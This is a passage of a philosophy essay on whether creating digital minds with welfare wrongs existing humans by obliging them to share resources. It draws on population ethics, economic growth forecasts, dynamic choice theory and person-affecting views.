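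In *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, Douglas (2013) suggests that ordinary humans could become less immune to permissible harm without the overall distribution of immunity getting worse. This might matter to someone who cares about that distribution, but the side-effect objection is about what happens to the ten humans.

### Beings with costly needs

Wasserman (2012), in *Devoured by our own children*, doubts that it would be wrong to create post-persons merely because their needs would take so many resources to meet. Ordinary cases give this doubt some support. Parents sometimes decide to have a child who they know will need expensive care for life, and the public may pay for much of it. Few people would say that these parents wrong the taxpayers, but that would be hard to deny if needing so many resources were enough to make it wrong to create someone.

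The third premise of the side-effect objection requires only that losses to other people count against creating someone, which is a weaker claim than the strict rule. In the parents' case, the cost to each taxpayer is tiny, and public support for disabled people is a form of insurance that any taxpayer might need one day. Each of the ten humans, by contrast, loses more than half of their welfare. Wasserman's doubt is therefore a good reason to reject the strict rule, but not to ignore losses of that size.

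Part of Agar's (2012) reply to commentators, *Still afraid of needy post-persons*, addresses whether post-persons are possible. The philosopher Allen Buchanan had argued that nobody can describe what would give a being a higher moral status than a person. Agar answers that we should expect this, because if mice understood practical reasoning well enough to see why persons have a higher status than mice, they would be persons too.

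Not all of Agar's critics dispute this point. Persson grants it in the commentary *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) and discusses only whether the consequences would be so bad that taking even a moderate risk of them would be wrong.

### Equal status and stronger claims

Buchanan treats personhood as a threshold. A being that can reason about what to do and hold others accountable has the full moral status of a person, and becoming cleverer doesn't raise that status. Agar replies that there may be another, much higher threshold. He argues that rocks, sheep and people already have three different levels of status, so it would be surprising if no possible being had a fourth.

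Agar needs this reply, but the two-step argument does not depend on it. If each digital mind had exactly the same moral status as a human, ninety minds at 20 would still have strong claims on ten humans at 105, just as ninety poor humans would. A stronger claim does not require a higher status, even though, as Sparrow observes, a being with more or stronger interests would more or less automatically have a higher status if status depended on interests. A patient in agony has a stronger claim to the last dose of morphine than a patient with a headache, although both have the same moral status.

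If humans and digital minds have equal status, the danger to humans is less extreme than the one Agar describes. Humans would keep their current protection against lethal experiments, so they would mainly risk losing resources and perhaps political power. They would also have a better chance of compensation than Agar's monkeys, whose lower status puts them last on the waiting list. Humans would have the same priority as the digital minds.

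Agar's post-persons can also choose whether to use humans. In *Engendering Moral Post-persons*, Crutchfield points out that a permission to sacrifice humans is a reason not to create post-persons only if we can expect them to use it. Crutchfield expects morally superior beings to resemble the best humans, such as Leopold Socha, a Polish sewer inspector who risked his life to help Jews hide from the Nazis in the sewers of Lvov. Such beings would put human interests before their own.

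Even generous digital minds could leave humans with fewer resources. If humans owe the minds a share, they owe it whether or not the minds ask for it, unless the minds give up their claims. The loss to humans therefore depends less on how the minds behave than on whether humans do their duty.

The best counterexample to the third premise also involves equal status. When parents have a second child, the first usually gets less attention and a smaller inheritance. Both children have equally strong claims on their parents. Yet few people would say that the parents have wronged the first child, even if having a brother or sister never makes up for the loss.

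One explanation is that the first child was never entitled to everything the parents had. Another is that the loss is usually modest. A child who went hungry because the parents kept having more children would have a real complaint against the parents, but not against the younger children for eating. The ten humans do not go hungry in B, and their lives there are still well worth living. But they lose far more than most older siblings do, and the resources they give up belonged to them.

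## When sharing leaves existing humans worse off overall

The ten humans lose by sharing because their digital minds are not very productive. If the minds' work had been worth far more, the humans could have given away most of what they owned and still been better off than in A. They would then have suffered no net harm, and the second premise of the side-effect objection would be false.

### The break-even condition

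Let R be the resources humans would have if nobody made digital minds. If creating the minds multiplies total resources by G, and humans keep a share s of the new total, they have s × G × R. This is less than R only if s × G is below 1. For example, if humans keep a tenth of everything, they end up with less unless the total grows at least tenfold.

If H humans and D digital minds all receive the same amount, the human share of the total, s, is H/(H + D). Humans as a group then lose only if G is below 1 + D/H. With 8 billion humans and 80 billion digital minds, D/H is 10, so humans gain only if G exceeds 11.

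The running example falls well short of this, if we treat its welfare figures as resources. The total in B is four times the total in A, but ten times as many individuals share it, so each human has 40 instead of 100.

Extra resources usually do less for people who already have plenty. This affects how much welfare humans gain or lose, but it doesn't change the break-even point, as long as more resources always make a human at least slightly better off.

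### Two baselines

Now suppose that the 80 billion minds make the economy 22 times as large. If humans kept everything, they would be 22 times as rich as they would have been without the minds. If they shared equally with the minds, they would give up ten-elevenths of that wealth but still be twice as rich as if nobody had made the minds.

Whether creating digital minds harms existing humans depends only on how they fare compared with never creating the minds. In the running example, they lose 60 units on that comparison. They lose 65 units compared with creating the minds and keeping everything, but this measures how much they lose to the duty to share once the minds exist. The two comparisons are easy to confuse here because the losses are almost the same.

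A world without digital minds might still be much richer than the present one, because humans could build AI systems without welfare that might do the same work. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents said that economically valuable work doesn't require experience, and gave this as a reason to expect AI to match humans at almost all such work before digital minds arrive. The median respondent gave digital minds only a 27.5% chance of coming first. If AI without welfare can do everything useful, adding digital minds leaves G at about 1, and humans lose whatever share the minds receive.

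But if nobody can build very capable AI without also creating digital minds, the whole economic benefit of that AI belongs in G. The survey gives this idea a little support, since the median respondent expected humans to have deliberately created only 37% of the digital minds that exist ten years after the first one. Still, minds created by accident may have been avoidable, so forecasts of growth from AI are best treated as upper limits on G.

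### Other rules for sharing

Equal payments might leave digital minds living much better than humans, because the minds may be cheaper to support. In Shulman and Bostrom's imaginary case, the energy that supports one month of human life could support 120 months of digital life. If all costs followed this pattern and the aim was an equal standard of living, each human would receive 120 times as much as each mind. With ten minds per human, G would then have to exceed only 1 + 10/120, or about 1.08. Accepting the comparison with disability benefits in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* could therefore reduce the growth that humans need from elevenfold to about 8%.

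If resources should go wherever they produce the most welfare, humans lose out when digital minds need fewer resources to produce the same welfare. If a mind always gains more than a human from the next unit of resources, humans receive nothing, however much the economy grows. Shulman and Bostrom say that if everyone followed simple utilitarianism, humans would hand over everything and die out once they were no longer useful. Humans would keep something if the minds' gains from extra resources eventually tailed off. But a mind can use extra resources to run faster, and Shulman and Bostrom expect its gains to stay nearly proportional to the resources it uses until the hardware approaches its technical limits.

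In Shulman and Bostrom's example of a universal basic income, either of two ways of dividing the money could hurt humans. Equal payments shrink as digital minds multiply. If the state instead spends the money where it does the most good, it will buy a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. The example covers only state payments, so humans who own land or shares could live on those. But Shulman and Bostrom add that democratic principles would give a large digital majority control over property rights as well.

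Shulman and Bostrom also compare three ways of dividing the world's resources: all to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 0.01% to humans and the rest to super-beneficiaries. For a utilitarian who cares about total welfare, the third division is about 99.99% as good as the second. They suggest that for ordinary humans it may be more than 90% as good as the first, because digital minds would make the world so rich.

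Humans with 0.01% of all resources would be at least as wealthy as they are now only if total resources grew at least 10,000-fold. The critic at Arb Research objects that Shulman and Bostrom don't explain the 90% figure, and guesses that they are relying on diminishing returns. The critic adds that Bostrom once suggested that people in a rich future might find new and expensive ways to live extremely well, in which case humans would miss the other 99.99%. This objection is fair, but the figure seems to be based on comparing a small part of an enormous total with the whole of it, which is the wrong baseline for deciding whether creating digital minds harms humans. If resources grew 100,000-fold, 0.01% of them would make humans ten times as rich as they are now, even if they could have had far more by keeping everything.

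### Copying until nothing is left over

These calculations all hold the number of minds fixed. Suppose instead that everyone receives an equal share, and that people or digital minds make another copy whenever the copy's share would be enough to run it. Copying then continues until each share is only just enough to run a digital mind. If the economy doubles, the number of minds roughly doubles too, and each human is no better off. On the energy figures above, each human would end up with 1/120 of what they need to stay alive.

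*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains that before the industrial age, the supply of land was fixed, so each extra worker added less to output than the last, and people reproduced until an extra worker produced only enough to live on. Shulman and Bostrom write that the same kind of growth among digital minds would make claims to transfers "effectively insatiable". Human populations grow slowly enough for governments to ignore this danger for a long time, but Bostrom and Shulman think a basic income open to digital minds would require limits on the minds' reproduction in the short run. Without such limits, the second premise is true however productive the minds are.

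### Forecasts of numbers and growth

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, estimates the number of digital minds in two ways, by adding up the likely demand for different uses, such as virtual friends and office workers, and by starting from the supply of computing power. Shiller counts AI systems with observable traits such as stable goals, personality and general intelligence, and leaves open whether they have welfare.

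Caviola and Saad asked respondents about digital minds' total welfare capacity rather than their number. The median respondent expected it to match that of a trillion humans within ten years of the first digital mind. The mean was almost 500 years, even excluding those who answered "never", because a few respondents expected very slow growth.

The table shows how much growth humans would need under equal sharing, assuming 8 billion humans. The last row counts one human's worth of welfare capacity as one mind.

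| Forecast | Digital minds | G must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Shiller, median estimate from demand, 2045 | 0.87 billion | 1.11 |
| Shiller, high estimate from demand, 2050 | 91 billion | 12.4 |
| Shiller, optimistic estimate from computing power, 2050 | 284 billion | 36.5 |
| Caviola and Saad, median, ten years after the first digital mind | 1 trillion | 126 |

Even the 284 billion minds in the third row would use only 0.1% of the projected computing power. Shiller thinks demand will probably limit the number of minds before computing power does.

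Forecasts of growth vary at least as widely. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to suppose that AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Under that assumption, the median economist expected the US economy to be growing 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.5% in their ordinary forecast. That would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than in the ordinary forecast, which already allows for some AI progress. If G were 1.25 worldwide, humans could share equally with only 2 billion digital minds before becoming worse off.

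Other forecasts are much higher. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several scenarios for the world economy. AI adds about 0.12% a year in one based on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, but growth reaches 18% a year in one based on a study by Korinek and Suh, and 30% in one based on forecasts by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Ten years at 18% would make the economy roughly 4.3 times as large as it would be at the historical trend of about 2%. Ten years at 30% would make it about 11.2 times as large, which is just enough for humans to break even if they share with 80 billion digital minds.

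Growth could be this fast if machines replaced human labour completely. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain that the number of workers now limits how much output extra machines can add. If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, this limit would disappear. They calculate that long-run growth could then be more than ten times faster, even if land and other natural resources still held it back. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that industrial output could then double every few years, or even every few months.

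Automated research could speed up growth further. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which better technology speeds up research and higher output pays for more of it. In a simulation with full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere, output heads towards infinity within six years, although a real economy would meet physical limits first.

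Those limits matter for the 0.01% allocation. At 30% a year, the economy would take about 35 years to grow 10,000-fold. But Trammell and Korinek put human energy use at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. If the true fraction is close to that, using 10,000 times as much energy would take about twice the sunlight that reaches the surface. An economy that large would have to use energy much more efficiently or get it from another source.

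Combining the highest forecast for D with the lowest for G would exaggerate the danger. The economists expected modest growth partly because businesses take decades to adopt new technology. If 80 billion digital workers already had jobs, much of that delay would be over. The danger is greater if most of the minds are not workers, and Shiller's median projection consists mainly of companions, personal assistants and game characters. These might add little to output while having the same claim to resources as a digital engineer. But many would run only part of the time. Shiller assumes a virtual friend is active for six hours a week, so it might need much less support than a mind that runs constantly.

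### Which humans lose

Even if humans gain as a group, some may lose. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. When immigrants have different skills from existing workers, existing workers' total wages rise, but wages can fall in the jobs immigrants do best. A shortage of land can reverse even the overall gain. And if machines can replace workers everywhere, wages become a tiny fraction of all income, so people who own nothing may get little from a very rich economy.

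Equal sharing would help many of these people. If there are 80 billion minds and G is exactly 11, a human who would otherwise have had average wealth breaks even. One who would have had twice the average loses half their wealth, and one who would have had half the average doubles theirs. So the second premise can be true of rich humans and false of poor ones. The running example doesn't show this difference because all ten humans start at 100.

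### Early and late additions

The first digital minds might benefit humans even if later ones harm them. Under equal sharing, an extra mind makes everyone else richer only if it adds more to the total than the share it receives. People would probably give the first minds the most valuable work, and later ones would have less left to do. Suppose ten humans add minds in three batches and share all resources equally after each batch.

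| Digital minds | Total resources | Share of each human and mind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 200 |
| 40 | 5,000 | 100 |
| 90 | 5,500 | 55 |

The first ten digital minds each add 300 units of resources, which doubles each human's share. The next thirty add about 33 each, and each human's share falls back to its starting level. The last fifty add 10 each, which leaves humans with just over half of what they started with.

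If humans make forty minds in a single decision, no human is worse off than if they had made none. But if the first ten minds already exist, making thirty more leaves each human 100 worse off. A company that makes the later minds can't justify them by citing the benefits of the first ten, since humans would have had those benefits anyway.

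## Whether creation can be judged apart from the sharing that follows

In the running example, creating the digital minds gives each human 5 more, and only the later sharing takes 65 away from them. A defender of the two-step argument can therefore say that the side-effect objection is directed at the wrong act, and that only the gain matters to whether creation is acceptable.

### Choosing among three outcomes at once

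Suppose the ten humans can press one of three buttons, for A, A+ or B, and nothing they do later can change the result. Boonin-Vail (1996), in *Don't stop thinking about tomorrow*, argues that a paradox about such choices has a solution, even if Parfit's paradox about outcomes does not. As Parfit reports the paradox about choices, most people would believe that choosing A+ is no worse than choosing A, choosing B is better than choosing A+, and choosing B is worse than choosing A. Boonin-Vail suggests that the first belief is about a choice between A and A+ alone. If B is also available, A+ may be a worse choice than A, and the three beliefs no longer conflict.

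This works only if a new option can change how two old ones compare. Boonin-Vail defends that claim with a complicated principle about choosing between future populations, but Parfit thinks simpler cases are enough. In one of them, you can save a stranger from losing an arm by making a great sacrifice. Doing so would be admirable, but doing nothing is also permissible. If you could instead save both of the stranger's arms by making the same sacrifice, it would be perverse and wrong to save only one. Doing nothing would still be permissible, because the sacrifice would still be so great. So saving one arm was a better choice than doing nothing, but becomes a worse one when you could save both.

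Parfit's other case is closer to that of digital minds. A woman can either have a child with a mild handicap or have no child, and both choices seem permissible. If she could also have the same child without the handicap, having the child with it would be wrong. She could still permissibly have no child, because then there would be no child she had failed to benefit. Likewise, humans who choose A+ leave ninety minds at 20 when those minds could have been at 40, while humans who choose A leave no mind worse off than it could have been.

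The comparison is imperfect, because saving the second arm requires no extra sacrifice from the rescuer, while raising the minds from 20 to 40 takes 65 from each human. Someone might think this too much to demand, in which case A+ could be permissible even when B is available. But that person has rejected the second premise of the two-step argument, and on their view the humans can keep their 105.

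Parfit accepts that these cases solve Boonin-Vail's paradox, but thinks they show only that the beliefs are coherent and give no reason to believe that choosing B is worse than choosing A. Nor is the belief justified just because nobody has refuted it, since the same is true of the claim that Queen Victoria had an even number of hairs on her head at her coronation. Someone who thinks B is the better outcome needs another reason not to choose it, and Parfit points out that there is no moral rule against having more than two children.

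The loss to the ten humans is such a reason. But if they are choosing for themselves, it may show only that they are free to refuse. Someone who sacrifices a great deal to save a stranger's arms does nothing wrong, and it seems the ten humans wouldn't either if they all chose B out of generosity. The loss is a much stronger reason for a prohibition when it falls on people who didn't choose it.

### The order of comparison

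In *Path Independence and a Persistent Paradox of Population Ethics*, Stewart shows that Boonin-Vail's solution violates Path Independence, the principle that the order in which people consider their options should make no difference to which ones are permissible. People should be able to split a large choice into smaller ones, discard the impermissible options at each stage, and always end up with the same answer.

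The woman's choices meet this requirement. Whichever two options she considers first, she ends up free to have no child or to have the child without the handicap. The ten humans' choices don't meet it if they prefer A+ to A because everyone in A gains, B to A+ because B is fairer, and A to B because each of them would lose 60 in B.

| Compared first | Winner | Compared with the third option | Final choice |
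|---|---|---|---|
| A and A+ | A+ | B | B |
| A+ and B | B | A | A |
| A and B | A | A+ | A+ |

The two-step argument follows the first row, and the side-effect objection follows the second. Stewart points out that anyone who controls the order in which people see their options can manipulate those who violate Path Independence. For example, a company that wanted to build digital minds could ask the public about A+ first and mention B later.

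Rendall suggests that such comparisons might go round in a circle because the available alternatives determine whose interests count. The same hundred individuals exist in A+ and B, so a choice between those two must consider all of them. In a choice between A and B, the humans are partly deciding whether the ninety minds will exist. This helps explain the circle but doesn't settle which option to choose.

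One could conclude that all three buttons are wrong. Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, considers a similar response to Parfit's paradox, that people should avoid situations where every option is wrong. Arrhenius is sceptical, because a plausible morality should always leave people at least one permissible option. The advice would also come too late for humans who already know how to make digital minds.

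There is a better case for following the second row. If choosing A+ would wrong the minds, the humans should rule it out before asking what is best for themselves. That leaves A and B, and A is better for every human. Path Independence still fails, because A+ would be permissible if B were unavailable, even though the humans would not choose B. But that seems tolerable here, since B's availability makes it unfair to leave the minds at 20.

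### Creating now and sharing later

In practice, humans will decide in two steps rather than choose among A, A+ and B all at once. They will first decide whether to make the minds. If they don't, they stay in A. If they do, A is no longer available, and they can either keep what they have and remain in A+ or share and move to B.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates this kind of problem with Ulysses, who must sail past the sirens. Ulysses would most like to hear them sing and then sail home. But he knows that if he is free when he hears them, he will want to stay on their island forever. He can instead have the crew tie him to the mast, which is humiliating but gets him home.

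There are three well-known ways to approach such a decision. A naive chooser starts along the most attractive path through the decision tree without considering what they will want later, like a Ulysses who sails unrestrained and never gets home. A sophisticated chooser predicts their later decision and chooses the first step accordingly, like a Ulysses who asks to be tied to the mast. A resolute chooser makes a plan at the start and sticks to it, even if they would later prefer to do something else.

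Suppose the ten humans want the best result for themselves when they decide whether to create the minds, but will meet their obligations to the minds once the minds exist.

- Naive humans see that the three paths lead to 100, 105 and 40. They make the minds in order to get 105, then recognize their duty, share, and end up with 40.
- Sophisticated humans start from the second decision. They know that they will share, so they are really choosing between 100 and 40, and they don't make the minds.
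- Resolute humans plan to make the minds and keep everything. They carry out the plan and stay at 105, with the minds at 20.

Anyone who judges the creation of digital minds by the gain of 5 alone is reasoning like the naive humans. That gain lasts only until the humans share their resources, which they already know they will have to do.

Resolute choice looks like a way to keep it. The usual doubt about resolute choice is whether it makes sense to act against one's own preferences merely because of an earlier plan. Here there is also a moral problem. The sirens' song distorts Ulysses's judgment, so he has good reason to distrust what he will want when he hears it. The humans' judgment is not distorted when they decide to share. They are responding to claims that did not exist when they made the plan, and a plan made by one side can't cancel the other side's claims. A couple can't escape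 the duty to feed a child by firmly deciding, before conceiving it, that they won't. (Whether the makers could give the minds weaker claims from the start is a separate matter.)

The humans' preferences are circular, and people with circular preferences can often be exploited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Alex, who prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each improvement. After three trades, Alex has the original computer and three dollars less. Some versions of this trap work even on people who foresee every trade. The ten humans are safer in one way, because they can avoid the sequence by refusing the first step. But if they take it, they can't trade their way back to A, whereas Alex gets back to the original computer.

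Foresight is harder when creation happens gradually. The same entry describes the philosopher Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can permanently turn it up by one setting for $10,000. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each increase seems worth the money, but the highest settings are excruciating. Digital minds could arrive in a similar way. If 8 billion humans already share equally with a billion minds, another mind that produces nothing costs each human only about a nine-billionth of their income. Someone who considered each new mind separately would never find one worth refusing. So even a sophisticated chooser has to consider the whole series of additions, not just the next one and the sharing that follows it.

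People may not plan this carefully. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* reports an experiment in which most subjects were naive or resolute and very few were sophisticated. The experiment did not involve duties to digital minds, so it is only weak evidence about how humans would approach this choice. But it gives some reason to doubt that creators will take a later duty into account just because they could have predicted it.

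### Actualism and possibilism

Sophisticated choice is advice about how to get what one wants. Philosophers disagree about whether moral obligations work the same way, and their standard example is Professor Procrastinate. *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (Chung 2019) retells a version in which Procrastinate is the best person to review a certain book. The best outcome is that he accepts the invitation and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and nobody would review the book, which is the worst outcome. If he declines, somebody less suitable can review it.

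Actualists think what Procrastinate ought to do now depends on what he would actually do later, so he ought to decline. Possibilists think it depends on what he could do later, so he ought to accept, because the best he can do is accept and then write. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), the two sides can agree about what Procrastinate is able to do but disagree about which of those things matter to his obligations.

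The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, who defended actualism in 1986, hold that the value of an option is the value of what would actually happen if the agent took it. They accept that Procrastinate has a duty to decline the invitation, and also a duty to accept it and finish the review. Although he can't do both, they argue in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) that he can still do everything he ought to do. On their view, he ought to say no only because he wouldn't write if he said yes, so if he did say yes and write, he would have had no duty to say no.

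The two duties come from different sets of options. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter's distinction between evaluating options and selecting the right set of them. If the question is whether to make digital minds, the options are to make them or not, and the value of making them includes whatever humans would do next. Actualism therefore rules out judging their creation apart from what follows.

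What actualists and possibilists would tell the ten humans depends on how they rank the three outcomes.

| Ranking, best first | If humans will share | If humans will keep everything |
|---|---|---|
| B, A+, A | Both: create | Both: create |
| B, A, A+ | Both: create | Actualist: don't create. Possibilist: create |
| A+, A, B | Actualist: don't create. Possibilist: create | Both: create |
| A first, the others in either order | Both: don't create | Both: don't create |

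The first ranking goes by total welfare. Someone might hold the second if they welcomed a world of equals but thought it better to have no digital minds than to exploit them. This second ranking has the same structure as Procrastinate's case. If humans won't share, a possibilist still tells them to make the minds, because they could share, and the result is exploitation, the outcome ranked last. Possibilists can reply that people also have a conditional obligation not to create the minds if they won't share.

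The third ranking counts only the welfare of the ten humans, and it makes both theories look bad. A possibilist tells humans who will share to make the minds anyway, because they could keep everything. An actualist tells humans to make the minds if they will treat them unfairly, but not if they will treat them fairly. Critics already complain that actualism lets people escape obligations by having a bad character. Here it would also permit people with a bad character to create minds that it forbids better people to create.

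The trouble comes from ranking A+ first. Anyone who accepts that sharing is a duty can't treat keeping everything as the best thing the humans could do. The side-effect objection is more plausible if A ranks first, above B because B leaves each human 60 worse off, and above A+ because in A+ the humans wrong the minds. On that ranking, the humans should not create the minds whether or not they will share, and it doesn't matter whether actualism or possibilism is true. But the ranking requires both a concern for existing humans and the judgment that it is worse to create someone and fail them than not to create them, which Parfit's case of the child supports.

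Some philosophers take a position between the two theories and count only the later acts that people can secure now. In *Probabilism*, Cohen and Timmerman call a sequence of acts securable if the agent can form an intention now that would lead them to carry it out. This position could matter to someone with the second ranking. On this view, if humans could commit themselves to sharing before they made the minds, for instance through a law they were sure to keep, they should do so and then create them. They should not create the minds if no present decision would make them share.

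### When somebody else makes the later choice

Procrastinate would have to write the review himself, but a company that makes digital minds might leave the sharing to everyone else. The dispute between actualists and possibilists would then have much less bearing on the company, because possibilists judge people by the best series of acts that they themselves can perform, and other people's decisions are not among the company's acts. The company can't defend itself by saying that the public could have refused to share, any more than a speeding driver could by saying that the pedestrians could have jumped out of the way.

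The company might still say that the public's free decision came between its own act and the loss. The Prindle Institute recounts Parfit's example of someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where a child steps on it a hundred years later. Leaving the glass harms the child despite the delay, so the passage of time alone doesn't excuse the company. But the public's decision to share has no counterpart in the example, since the child doesn't decide to be cut.

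Sometimes the person who makes a later decision seems to bear most of the responsibility. If a shop sells a kitchen knife and the customer stabs somebody with it, we blame the customer and not the shop. We do so partly because the shop had no way of knowing, and we would think worse of a shopkeeper who had heard the customer threaten to do it. Another reason is that the customer had a duty not to stab anyone, and the shop was entitled to rely on that.

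When the later act is a duty, the earlier act can't be judged apart from it. Suppose you want to row out to an island although the forecast is terrible. There is nothing wrong with rowing to an island. But if you get into trouble, the only person who can reach you is a fisherman, who will lose his boat rescuing you and will go because he ought to. He will act freely and do nothing wrong, but his loss is still a strong reason for you to stay at home. You can't dismiss this reason by saying that the trip itself harms nobody and that the rescue is his decision.

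The duty to share makes it harder for the makers of digital minds to deny responsibility for the humans' loss. If the minds robbed the humans, the makers could blame the minds, though this would be a poor excuse if the makers had expected the robbery. When humans lose resources by doing their duty, the makers have no later wrongdoer to blame, and they can't say that the humans should have refused. The humans' sharing also doesn't show that they consented to the obligation.

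If the company's managers expect the public to refuse to share, this complaint doesn't apply to them. The public is then mainly to blame for wronging the minds, but the managers are also open to the complaint that they created ninety individuals to sell the minds' work, expecting that nobody would give them what they were owed.

It also matters whether the people who lose resources agreed to create the minds. If all ten humans make the minds together, knowing the full consequences, each loses 60 and none has much of a complaint against the others. If nine vote to do it and the tenth votes against, the tenth loses just as much and does have a complaint, which the majority's approval may not remove.

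Now suppose that one human makes all ninety minds and promises to support them alone. At the example's rate of exchange, one human's sacrifice of 65 would give the minds 180, which is enough to raise nine minds from 20 to 40, or all ninety from 20 to 22. Someone who makes nine minds can therefore provide everything they are owed, and the other humans have no grounds to object. If the creator makes ninety, the same sacrifice leaves a large claim unmet. The promise excuses only the part that the creator can provide, and the other nine humans owe the rest unless only creators owe their minds anything, as Narveson thought was normally true of parents.

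### When the duty is only probable

So far we have assumed that the humans know they will share. Suppose instead that they will share with probability p. Each human's expected welfare after creating the minds is then 105 − 65p, which is below the 100 they would have without creating them whenever p is greater than 1/13, or about 7.7%. The threshold is this low because each human stands to lose 60 if they share and gain only 5 if they don't. If creation would instead raise each human to 200 without sharing, and sharing would still bring them down to 40, creation would lower their expected welfare only if p were greater than 62.5%.

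Such a calculation leaves out why the humans might not share. They might build systems that turn out to have no welfare, and so are not digital minds. Then there is nobody to share with, and the humans do no wrong by keeping their 105. Or the systems might have welfare and the humans might ignore it. Each human still gets 105, but only by wronging ninety others. A company that argued for creation on the ground that humans would probably refuse to share would be relying on that wrong to justify its plan.

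Humans might also share by mistake with machines that only seem to have welfare. They would lose as much as if they had shared with real minds, and nobody would benefit. Their expected loss therefore depends on how likely they are to share, whether or not the duty is real. If humans build the systems and are still unsure whether the systems have welfare, they may have to give up something as a precaution.

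The risk is also hard to spread. People can insure their houses because fires rarely destroy every house at once. But if the minds are all of the same kind, they probably all have claims or all lack them, so the ten humans would win or lose together and none could compensate the others.

The best protection would be to learn more before making many minds. If the humans built one system first and found out whether it had welfare, they would risk owing something to one mind instead of ninety. That would help only if they could find out reliably and were still willing to stop if it did have welfare.

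## Which person-affecting views forbid the creation

The last premise of the side-effect objection is that person-affecting views forbid creation that leaves existing humans worse off. But these views differ on whose losses matter and whether anything can make up for them. Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, defines them as views on which the moral importance of a person's welfare depends on when, or in which possible outcomes, that person exists.

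We can test the premise by applying each view to the running example twice. In the first test, the ten humans can choose A, A+ or B. In the second, they can choose only A or B, which is how the decision looks to a sophisticated chooser who expects to share. Most of the views don't specify how to combine gains and losses, so we will add up the welfare of everyone who counts.

### Views that count only some people

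On presentism, only people alive at the time of the choice count. On necessitarianism, the only people who count are those who will exist whatever the choosers do. The ten humans belong to both groups and the digital minds to neither, so both views imply the same verdict in this example.

With all three options open, the humans have 1,000 in A, 1,050 in A+ and 400 in B. The minds don't count yet, so A+ is best even though the minds get 20 in it when they could have had 40.

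Suppose the humans therefore make the minds. Their next choice is between A+ and B. A presentist now has to count the minds because they are alive, and a necessitarian has to count them because they exist in both remaining outcomes. The hundred individuals have a total of 2,850 in A+ and 4,000 in B, so both views now require B. A naive presentist who sets out for A+ therefore ends up in B. A sophisticated presentist foresees this, compares the humans' total of 1,000 in A with their 400 in B, and stays in A.

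So these views forbid the creation only if the humans expect to share. If the humans could bind themselves in advance to keep everything, presentism would favour creating the minds and leaving them at 20. That is hard to accept, because the minds would have a real complaint once they existed, and everyone could foresee it.

A more familiar objection concerns miserable lives. In Thornley's example, Nikita imposes a small cost on existing people to prevent the creation of a huge number of people with awful lives. If those people don't count at all, Nikita acts wrongly, which seems absurd. Defenders can adopt an asymmetric version, on which the bad lives of extra people count but their good lives don't. This gives the right answer about Nikita, but it still doesn't count the lives of the minds in A+, because a life at 20 is worth living.

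Few philosophers hold either view in a pure form. Thornley classes Frances Kamm's view as largely presentist, but thinks David Heyd moves between presentism and necessitarianism. Narveson's 1973 article, the source of the slogan about making happy people, seems to Thornley to be mostly actualist. Actualism is a third family of views, and it gives quite different verdicts. So we can't tell from the slogan alone whether to forbid the creation.

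### Discarding the unfair option first

In 1994 the economist Partha Dasgupta proposed a two-stage view that avoids the presentist's change of mind. Choosers first discard any outcome that is worse than another outcome with exactly the same people. They then compare the remaining outcomes and pick the one that is best for the people who exist in all of them.

The humans first discard A+ in favor of B, since the same hundred individuals exist in both. They then choose A over B because A is better for them. If only A and B are available from the start, there is nothing to discard and they again choose A. They don't need foresight to reach this answer, because they discard A+ whether or not they expect to share later.

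The weakness is in the first stage, which applies only when two outcomes contain exactly the same people. Suppose B had 91 digital minds instead of 90, all at 40. The first stage would then no longer eliminate A+, and the second stage would select it because it gives the humans 1,050. But adding one happy mind to B can't make it acceptable to leave the other ninety at 20.

One repair is to discard any outcome if another has both higher total welfare and higher average welfare. The enlarged B has a total of 4,040 and an average of 40, while A+ has a total of 2,850 and an average of 28.5, so A+ is discarded. A is kept because its average is 100, and the humans choose it. This works here, but total and average welfare don't measure effects on particular people, so a defender would have to explain why they should be used to rule out outcomes.

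### Minimizing harm

In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham proposes that people should do whatever causes the least harm. The harm in an outcome is the total amount by which the people who exist in it fall short of their peak welfare. A person's peak is the highest welfare they would have in any of the available outcomes, counting outcomes in which they don't exist as zero.

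In the running example, each human's peak is 105, in A+, and each digital mind's peak is 40, in B.

| | Shortfall of each human | Shortfall of each digital mind | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | none exist | 50 |
| A+ | 0 | 20 | 1,800 |
| B | 65 | 0 | 650 |

A does the least harm, so the humans must choose it. If only A and B are available, each human's peak falls to 100. A then does no harm and B does 600, so the humans must still choose A. Adding more minds to B or making their lives better would not change this second result. If B contained a million minds at 1,000 each, they would all be at their peak, and B would still do 600 harm while A did none.

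(Meacham also pairs up different people who might be created, so that having a child with a hard life instead of a different child with a better one counts as a harm. This makes no difference here, because A+ and B contain the same minds.)

On this view, as on Dasgupta's, adding an option can change how two existing ones compare. The humans should choose A+ if B is unavailable, but A if B is available. Meacham treats this as a strength. Most people's pairwise judgments about Parfit's three outcomes form a cycle. Meacham proves that anyone who accepts all three judgments, and thinks that people always have some permissible option, must let a third option affect how the other two compare.

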